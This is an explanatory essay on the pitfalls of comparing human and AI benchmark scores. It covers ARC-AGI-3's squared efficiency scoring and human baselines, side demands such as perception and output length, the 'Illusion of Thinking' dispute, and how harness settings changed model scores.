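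| What the model does in a five-level game | Game score |
|---|---|
| Finishes all five levels in as many moves as people | 100% |
| Finishes all five in twice as many moves | 25% |
| Finishes all five in ten times as many moves | 1% |
| Finishes the first two in as many moves as people, then fails | 20% |
| Finishes the first two in twice as many moves, then fails | 5% |
| Finishes only the first, in five times as many moves | 0.27% |

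A model that wins the whole game slowly may score only slightly higher, or much lower, than one that never gets past the second level. In practice, a model that needs ten times the human number of moves would not earn even 1%, because official tests stop a model once it has used five times that number on a level. ARC Prize set this limit because a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

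Very low scores are especially hard to interpret because different kinds of performance can produce the same score. A model that finished the easy first level of every five-level game, as slowly as the rules allow, would score 0.27%. So would a model that finished the first level at human speed in one game out of 25 and no levels in the others. Both are very close to the 0.26% in the launch announcement. The public games have between six and ten levels, so early progress earns less than in these examples. Finishing the first two levels at human speed is worth 14% in a six-level game and about 5% in a ten-level one.

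### Which human sets the baseline

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten first-time players. ARC Prize had left out the best player to avoid setting the baseline by an unusually good performance. It later switched to the median player on each level and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%.

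ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the best move count, however well someone played afterwards. With the second-best player as the baseline, a player could lose much of their score to bad luck. Second, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still get less than 100% for the game, because the extra efficiency earned no credit. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and models.

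One reason for the small effect may be that the new baseline is the median of the players who finished the level, not of everyone who tried it. If only two or three people finish, the second-best player still sets the baseline, and if four or five finish, the third-best does. Few people finish the last levels of the harder games, and those levels count most. A rise of half a percentage point also makes almost no difference to a person who scores 50%, but it would nearly triple a score of 0.26%.

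Under either rule, the average tester scores well below 100%, because many people do not finish and about half of those who finish a level use more moves than the median. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders use ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score because the post defends its own model's performance, but others can check the estimate against the human replays that ARC Prize has released.

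The launch slogan's 100% for people and 0.26% for AI are therefore not on the same scale, as The Decoder pointed out at the time, because only the AI score accounts for efficiency. Under the models' scoring rule, the human score would have been closer to 48%, and probably lower on the harder private games. The gap in March would still have been enormous. By September, even the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7%, was above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

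### Arguments over the scoring rule

ARC Prize wants a score that penalises a system for trying moves at random until something works. Moves are also easy to count the same way for people and machines. The rule adapts a robotics measure that gives a robot credit for reaching its destination and more credit for taking a short route.

ARC Prize scores levels separately because long levels would otherwise dominate the score. In one game, the sixth level takes about 50 moves and the first takes fewer than five. Later levels count more because a player can sometimes finish the first by luck. Without the cap, a model that found a two-move trick on a 20-move level would earn a huge bonus that would hide its failures elsewhere.

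Squaring is more controversial. ARC Prize argues that, without it, a model that needs twice as many moves as people would still get 50%, which would make it hard to tell nearly human play from clearly worse play. Critics reply that squaring pushes mediocre performance towards zero, so the score is most informative about models already close to human efficiency. Squaring can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

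Squaring can also change which model scores higher. Suppose a test has two games, each with a single level. One model plays the first game at full human efficiency and the second at 20%, while another plays them at 60% and 70%. Without squaring, the second model wins by 65% to 60%. With squaring, the first wins by 52% to 42.5%. It is odd for a test of general intelligence to score models that play a few games very well above models that play all of them fairly well.

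The rule also counts only moves, so a model can reason at length before each one without losing points. Human testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened instead of planning carefully. They might have used fewer moves if they had been paid to save them. In this respect the human baseline is probably too easy for models to match, which counts against the critics' complaint that the rule is too harsh.

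ARC Prize's rule suits the claim that models learn new games less efficiently than people. To find out whether models can finish the games at all, a reader needs the share of levels they complete when allowed enough moves.

### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

The comparison also depends on who takes the test. ARC Prize's testers in San Francisco had varied jobs and levels of education, and were much closer to ordinary people than the doctoral students who often serve as testers for AI benchmarks. But they all came from one area and were willing to spend 90 minutes on puzzles.

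Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the reference group should be the whole world population. They propose giving each task a level of −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of all people who could do it. With a base-10 logarithm, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. A model's level would then have the same meaning on every benchmark.

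Nobody can give a test to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the world's success rate. They give it a group's test results, along with descriptions of that group and the world population. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best versions made small errors. That is encouraging, but predicting the results of other people who took the same test is much easier than predicting those of people who have never taken any such test.

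The human score also depends on participants' motivation. LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, and 242 of the 946 people who started the evaluation tasks did not finish their set. The average score was 64.2%, but it would have been 55.9% if those people had failed every remaining task and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

ARC Prize paid much more, at least $115 per session, but paying people for each success in a limited time encourages them to abandon hard tasks for easier ones. On ARC-AGI-3, players could spend about 20 minutes on a game, yet half of the unsuccessful plays that ended within that limit lasted less than five minutes. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but the 42% completion rate may still understate what players could do if they kept trying.

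The number of attempts is easier to match. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, people solved 47.8% of evaluation tasks on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. ARC Prize gives models two attempts, so their scores should be compared with 60.2%. The launch table for ARC-AGI-2 gives the three-attempt figure, 64.2%, as the human average on ARC-AGI-1, next to a note that all scores allow two attempts.

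*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions can change a human score. People answered 960 two-choice questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. Some saw the image for only 80 milliseconds, others for as long as they liked, and some saw the question before the image. Average accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image briefly and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points.

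The same change in conditions reversed many of the comparisons with AI. On the same questions, 13 of 20 models scored higher than people who only glimpsed the image, but only six scored higher than people who knew the question and took their time.

A test can also lower people's scores by demanding more than the skill it is meant to measure. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 60.6% even under the best conditions. They saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. If so, a model that outscored them would have done so partly because of the limits of their eyesight.

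A small human sample creates a different problem. SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trick. Its website reports that people without specialist knowledge average 83.7%, ahead of the best model it lists, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. The human average comes from nine people, and Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that they answered only some of the questions. The models answered every question five times.

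A lead of 1.8 points is weak evidence when only nine people took the test. If the standard deviation of their scores was 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the human average would run from about 76% to 91%, and the model's score is well inside that range. SimpleBench's heading states that everyday human reasoning still surpasses frontier models, which may be true, but this sample is too small to show it.

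### What researchers should report

Many benchmark papers give readers no way to judge such problems. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks that ask questions about images, and found that 52 gave no human score. Another 28 gave a score but not the number of people it was based on. Only one report mentioned a time limit. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found similar weaknesses in AI evaluations more generally, including small convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

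*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under the standard, a developer that compares a model with people should describe those people, how it recruited them and how it got them to perform at their best. It should also report their results and explain how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it with a poor sample, but readers would know that the sample was poor.

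Kang and colleagues also recommend that people and models get the same items, answer options and scoring. People should see the question first and take as long as they need. If a task depends on fine detail, they should be able to zoom in, or the researchers should state that the display limited the human scores.

ARC Prize meets many of these standards on ARC-AGI-3. It has published how it recruited its testers, what it paid them and how long they had, along with full replays of the public games. It also states that people and models got the same instructions. The main weakness is that the headline omits the average human score under the rule used for models.

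### Which claims a human score can support

A panel score of 100% supports the claim that the tasks are possible for people without special training, so when a model fails, it rules out the explanation that nobody could have passed. It does not show that any one person could solve every task, or that people in general outscore a model by a given number of points. Comparing a model with a panel would require pooling the model's attempts, or those of several models, in the same way.

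An average human score is the right comparison for a claim about typical people, as long as the testers resemble those people and worked under similar conditions. A model that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks beats the testers' average of 53%. But it may still fail tasks that many people find easy, and people who are good at puzzles may score far higher. Exceeding the average therefore doesn't mean that a model has reached the limit of human ability or of the benchmark.

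Expert scores support claims about specialist work. Romero and colleagues report that on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models score 85% to 88%. These scores support the claim that models answer such questions better than the typical specialist, but they are weak evidence about who would run an experiment better.

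Expert scores are harder to define for an exam that covers many fields. If a physicist answered the physics questions on Humanity's Last Exam and a classicist answered the Latin ones, their combined score would measure the collective knowledge of human specialists. A model that scored lower would not yet match that knowledge, although it might know far more than either specialist alone.

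## Demands of a task other than the ability it names

Even a fair human baseline does not show whether a model scores below it because of some demand other than the ability being tested. Psychologists who study infants and animals face the same problem, because their subjects can't explain their mistakes.

These psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 to explain mistakes in speech. Someone who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", and people who get lost in a very long sentence usually know the grammar but can't hold enough of the sentence in memory.

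Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish performance from competence. For example, babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

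Removing a side demand can also confirm a gap. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may only mean they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence of a gap in language ability than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

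### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, one of which is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier label a cat as a dog, which seems to prove that it works nothing like human vision. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool them. The changes they found also made the cat look more like a dog to people.

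Researchers can also test people under the machine's constraints. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants agreed with the machine more often than they would have by chance.

A fair comparison between people and machines sometimes requires different test materials for each. Some researchers selected fragments of photographs by testing people, whose accuracy collapsed once a fragment shrank to a critical size. Machine accuracy on the same fragments declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that machines recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. When Funke and colleagues selected fragments by testing machines instead, machine accuracy also collapsed abruptly.

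One gap between people and networks does not seem to come from the other demands of the test. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-classifying networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and none did much better than chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still at chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and better eyesight could not explain the difference. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked something that people have, though a more accommodating test might still show otherwise.

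In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. They observe that AI researchers use it almost exclusively to explain away successes, and rarely consider that a model might fail despite having the ability. They trace such failures to three kinds of cause:

- The task may have side demands, such as having to state a judgement about grammar.
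- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model, which can repeat its internal processing before it answers, got a question about glow sticks and jars wrong after a few repetitions and right after more.
- Another process in the network may interfere. Networks trained on a type of arithmetic can learn a general method and still do badly on new sums until they lose the answers they had memorised.

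Millière and Rathkopf also describe an unfair comparison whose result a later study overturned. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. But the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

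### Removing a demand without removing the task

These cases suggest testing a claimed gap by removing the side demand without changing the construct, then checking whether the failure remains, just as one could reprint the professors' booklet in normal type. If the failure disappears, the original result was poor evidence for the gap, provided the change did not also do part of the real task for the model.

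In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) describe a test with fewer side demands as purer, which doesn't necessarily mean easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but handling them is part of the ability it measures. Turning the sums into word problems adds reading to the test, even if the arithmetic stays the same.

The researchers tested 13 open models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on the same items in a more demanding and a less demanding format. For two kinds of reasoning problem, the models had to produce an answer in the more demanding format, but only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives in the less demanding one. For word prediction and grammar, the researchers either asked the model a question about the text or, in the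 less demanding format, read its probabilities directly.

The less demanding format generally gave better results, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. This effect of model size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they tested one model on two of the abilities at ten points during its training. The less demanding format revealed each ability earlier. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one. It can also make an ability seem to appear later, and more suddenly, than it did.

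But the less demanding format may also require less of the ability itself. One of the reasoning tests used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and a model passed an item if it rated the correct answer above the tempting one. Some small models rated the correct answer slightly higher, but when they had to write an answer, they mostly gave neither. Their passes are weak evidence of hidden reasoning ability. The case for hidden ability is stronger in an example from the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in which a model cannot answer in the required format on a test of whether it understands that other people can hold false beliefs. If that model consistently gives the right continuation of the story a higher probability, the format probably caused the failure.

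In one dispute about reasoning by analogy, researchers disagreed about whether the counting a task required was part of the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models match or beat the average person on puzzles about how one string of letters relates to another. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did much worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

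Millière and Rathkopf would count something as a side demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Counting seems to meet both conditions here. People also have to keep track of positions in the scrambled alphabet, but they can look back at the page, so the same demand hinders them less.

### Describing the puzzle before solving it

The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 require perception as well as reasoning, because a solver must see what is in the grids before finding the rule behind them. People do this so easily that they hardly notice it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that the same puzzle becomes much harder for people when it is written as rows of numbers. They suspected that models working from images fail such puzzles mainly because they misperceive the grids.

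To find out, the researchers split the task in two. A model first described each image separately, so that it could not compare the examples to find the rule. A model then received all the images and their descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle. The researchers compared the results with those of the usual method, in which the model gets only the images.

The study used three sets of puzzles in the style of ARC. Mini-ARC is a simplified ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of line drawings, works out what one group has in common, and sorts new drawings. In ACRE, the solver sees which combinations of objects make a board light up and predicts what other combinations would do. The study tested GPT-4o on the first two sets and LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, on ACRE.

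Descriptions raised the score on Mini-ARC from 8.1% to 20.1%, on Bongard-LOGO from 62% to 73%, and on ACRE from 22% to 34.5%. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for ACRE and LLaVA-1.5 still solved the problems, the score rose to 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93% by itself, so most of its lead over LLaVA-1.5 seemed to come from better perception.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 50 puzzles each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They assigned every failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. Their counts for the usual method give a higher share, 86% (103 of 120).

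This share overstates how many failures better perception would have prevented. A model that misreads a grid never gets a fair attempt at the reasoning, and might have failed at that too. The researchers' counts make it possible to work out how often the models solved the puzzles they had perceived correctly:

| Puzzle set | Solved, of those perceived correctly from images alone | Solved, of those perceived correctly with descriptions |
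|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 6 of 11 (55%) | 13 of 26 (50%) |
| Bongard-LOGO | 62 of 68 (91%) | 73 of 87 (84%) |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 describing | 12 of 18 (67%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |

On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o solved only about half of the puzzles it perceived correctly. At that rate, it would have scored about 50% if it had perceived all of them correctly. Perception errors would then explain most of the gap between 8% and 50%, but none of the gap between 50% and a perfect score.

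### Whether the descriptions also helped with the reasoning

The experiment isolates perception only if the descriptions left the reasoning as hard as before. Wang and colleagues think the descriptions may even have made it slightly harder, because the model had more information to reason about. In the table, the success rate on correctly perceived puzzles hardly changed, which is some evidence that the descriptions did not make the reasoning easier. However, they probably also added harder puzzles to that group, which could have hidden a benefit to reasoning.

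The descriptions may help the solver find the rule, because the researchers told the describing model to look for things people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Suppose the rule of a puzzle is "fill every ring with red". If a description lists twelve blue cells and their coordinates, the solver still has to discover the ring, while "a blue ring with an empty middle" reveals most of the rule. The model describes each image separately, so it can't compare them, but its description can still pick out the feature the rule depends on.

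Describing a puzzle's objects to the model may count as help with reasoning, depending on how the test defines reasoning. The ARC puzzles deliberately draw on the idea of an object, so someone could argue that dividing a grid into the right objects is part of abstract reasoning. A useful control would be to give the model equally long descriptions that list only cells and colours. If those raised scores just as much, the model probably failed because it misread cells. If only the descriptions of objects helped, the difficulty would be in dividing the grid into objects, which could count as either perception or reasoning.

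The study also did not use ARC-AGI, and its two models were already old when it came out. Some systems receive ARC grids as text, so they cannot misread a picture, though they may have trouble with the rows of numbers. The study shows that a model can fail a puzzle in this style because of perception. To learn how much of a particular ARC-AGI score this explains, researchers would have to measure it on ARC-AGI with the models that got that score.

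### Perception in ARC-AGI-3

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) argues that perception determines scores on ARC-AGI-3, although the designers tried to prevent this. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. When the level was a 64-by-64 table of numbers, the model had not completed it after 200 to 300 moves. With a picture of the same screen, it needed 12 to 24 moves, and when it could also write and run search programs, it needed six, compared with about ten for people.

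The effect is large, but it comes from a single trial on a single level. Running programs also does more than improve perception, because a program can search for a route. In another comparison, on a harder level, the model ran out of moves when it had only screenshots, but finished in six moves when it also had a written briefing on what each object was for and how the game worked. Working these things out is most of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure, so the briefing removed much of the construct along with the side demand.

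Banwait also built a program that automatically describes each screen without game-specific information. Its descriptions include exact facts, such as which objects the player can reach, and guesses about what those objects do. On the opening screens of two games, a model given these descriptions scored 25 of 28 points for understanding the scene, compared with 3 for an earlier text-only format. Banwait graded the answers knowing which format had produced each one.

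Two full runs on the 25 public games give a more informative comparison. An agent built on an open model scored 59.4% without the descriptions and 63.5% with them. If perception were the main obstacle, the descriptions would probably have helped more. But each score comes from a single run, the two runs may have differed in other settings, and the agent could write its own code to analyse the screen even without the descriptions. On the competition's hidden games, the agent's best score rose from 10.98 to 16.53 when Banwait added the descriptions, but he also changed how the agent managed its memory in the same version.

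According to Banwait, 72% of the points the agent lost in the run without descriptions came from levels it never finished, and the cause was "perceptual misinduction". The paper defines this as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. That definition includes errors of perception, such as mistaking a switch for a wall. It also includes seeing the switch clearly but being wrong about what it does, which is a failure to learn the game and the kind of failure ARC Prize set out to detect.

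### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about side demands began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
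- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues ran models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 25 samples at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was close to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. They concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

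Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that Apple's study had measured things other than reasoning. The most damaging objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple had included such cases and marked every model wrong on them. These failures are not evidence of a gap in reasoning, because a perfect reasoner would also have failed.

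Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

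The comment also had errors. After readers corrected its account of what the models had to write, Lawsen calculated that solutions for 12 or 13 disks would fit within the limits, but most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine. He then argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That may happen, but it is a weaker objection than saying the limits made success impossible.

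Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They removed the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the model could have run out of room. Stopping to save space would leave the answer unfinished, but it wouldn't explain a mistake that early.

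Long answers can also lower scores because each move adds a chance of error. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine disks. At the same error rate per move, it would be expected to solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, so 25 attempts would probably produce one success or none. The apparent sudden collapse of an ability may therefore be a steady error rate applied to twice as many moves. However, a steady rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

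### What happened when researchers removed the demands

In this dispute, several groups changed one demand of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at once, starting each new request from the position it had reached. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques et al., 2025) connected models to a simulated puzzle that tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move.

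| Study | Demand removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Finding a method, since the prompt contained one | Collapse at about the same size |
| Lawsen | Writing out every move | Programs for 15 disks nearly always correct, in few trials |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Writing one long answer | Consistent failure from about eight disks |
| Su and colleagues | Keeping track of the disks | Collapse at smaller sizes than before |

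Su and colleagues also repeated the original version of the test, and their token limit (a limit on the length of the output) cut off none of the answers. They concluded that token limits were not the main cause of the collapse. In the step-by-step version, the models often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. But working step by step has its own demands, such as coping with a growing record of past moves. The researchers also ran each test only once, and used models without long reasoning for the step-by-step version.

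The program results and the move-by-move results are compatible. The models could state the method but could not reliably carry it out one move at a time for a hundred moves or more. Lawsen counts stating the method as reasoning and treats writing out the moves as typing. Apple's researchers reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model can write one from memory. They wanted to know whether models can follow logical steps, and for that purpose carrying out the moves is part of the ability being tested.

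When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable cases of River Crossing, it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, which the models in Apple's study had failed to solve at three pairs. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a chart of accuracy against puzzle size can be misleading even if every puzzle on it has a solution.

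Apple's side showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 made real mistakes on puzzles they had enough output space to solve, and that giving them the method did not help. The critics showed that some of the reported failures were unavoidable, and that models could describe a solution they could not execute. Neither set of findings supports a claim about fundamental barriers. The models are also old now, and none of these experiments tested their successors. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, under the more favourable of its two test conditions, suggests that at least some language models can produce long sequences of correct moves.

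### When the side demand matters too

Apple's researchers also explain why they did not let the models use tools, comparing themselves to a mathematics teacher who sets an exam on integration. Software could do the integrals instantly, but the teacher wants to see whether the students understand integration. The researchers add that a model that cannot follow a sequence of steps can hardly be trusted to write complex programs or coordinate several tools. More generally, a capable agent should be able to read a simple diagram, keep track of where things are and finish a long list without a slip. If it can't, calling these "side demands" may just excuse a real gap in its abilities.

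This is a good argument, and Hu and Frank's results give it some support. The performance of larger and better-trained models drops less when a task becomes more demanding, so coping with such demands seems to improve as models become more capable. Abstract reasoning is only a small part of office work, for example, and someone who wants a model to do a whole job unaided should count every failure, whatever caused it.

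But the gap is still different from the one reported. A model that fails grid puzzles because it misreads pictures should also misread floor plans and circuit diagrams. If it fails because it cannot infer rules, it should also fail to infer them from text. The remedies also differ, because a simple program can list the objects in a grid but cannot supply a general ability to reason.

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability because of some other demand of the task, the failure gives little reassurance. A model that can plan an attack on a computer network but loses its place after a hundred steps cannot yet carry out the attack alone, but someone may be able to remove that obstacle in an afternoon by giving it a program to keep track of the steps.

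## How test settings moved ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It determines what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use, and it can include a program that keeps track of the model's steps. On ARC-AGI-3, changing only the harness has moved one model's score by 37 points.

The benchmark has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send to the developers' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for its annual competition. Scores on different sets are not comparable. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier for both people and models, and at least two models have scored higher on them than on the semi-private games. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

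### The plain harness of March 2026

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize tested them with a deliberately plain harness, without tools or advice about how to play. The model received each screen as text and replied with its next move. The prompt told it that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

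ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. People who have seen the games can build their own knowledge into the harness. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists the organization's own attempt to put as much human intelligence as possible into a harness for an AI agent, which scored 95.3% on the public games in April. Developers could also prepare a system for games of this kind, for example by training it on many imitations. ARC Prize wanted models to start like its human testers, who had never seen any of the games, and argued that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding".

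ARC Prize also had experimental evidence. It hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the Duke harness.

ARC Prize concluded that neither the interface nor the model's perception of the screens was the limiting factor, because the model could win through the same interface once it had the right strategy. That conclusion goes too far. The 97.1% score shows that the game can be won through this interface, but a plain harness could still lower scores on most games. The Duke harness also let the model run its own code to search and transform its record of earlier screens, which may have helped it read or remember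 them. *ARC-AGI-3* calls managing this record a central challenge, because the screens quickly fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

ARC Prize also concluded that gains from a custom harness do not carry over to games its builders have not seen. The two examples, TR87 and BP35, give this only mixed support. Neither was among the three games the builders had seen, and the harness worked on one but failed on the other.

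### What ARC Prize saw in 160 runs

By May, ARC Prize had tested two newer models with the plain harness. On the semi-private games, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why they did so badly, ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs on the public games, including the reasoning the models wrote down. It wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common patterns of failure:

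- A model saw what a move did but not how it fitted into the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen another key pour paint. It never combined the two into the plan it needed, which was to turn the container and then pour in order to copy a target pattern.
- A model mistook an unfamiliar game for one from its training data. GPT-5.5 played the game ls20 as if it were Breakout.
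- A model won a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but rarely turned them into a plan. In ar25, a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

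Descriptions of GPT-5.5's thinking are much more informative than its official score of 0.43%, but they come from different runs. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to explain itself.

### What the harness threw away

On 1 June, ARC Prize reported a problem with its prompt. GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, replied with only an action such as "ACTION1" and no written reasoning, so they had no notes to use in later moves. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the option to keep notes was only implicit in the original prompt and was made explicit in the new one. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost about $40,000.

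Scores from before and after this change are therefore not strictly comparable. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, eighteen times GPT-5.5's score. GPT-5.5 took the test with the old prompt, so part of the rise may have come from the new prompt.

OpenAI then looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol still scored so low and found two features of the harness that caused the model to lose earlier information. One feature discarded, after every move, the private chain of thought the model had written before its reply. The model could still see its past moves and any brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out again what the game was about and what its plan had been.

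The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, the limit left room for about 42 of the 64-by-64 screens. ARC Prize's replays include a run in which Opus 4.8 made about 490 moves on a single level.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private thoughts in the conversation, and compaction, which summarises an overlong conversation instead of deleting its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. OpenAI reports that both settings helped, but it used them together to get the 38.3%, so that score does not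 show how much each contributed.

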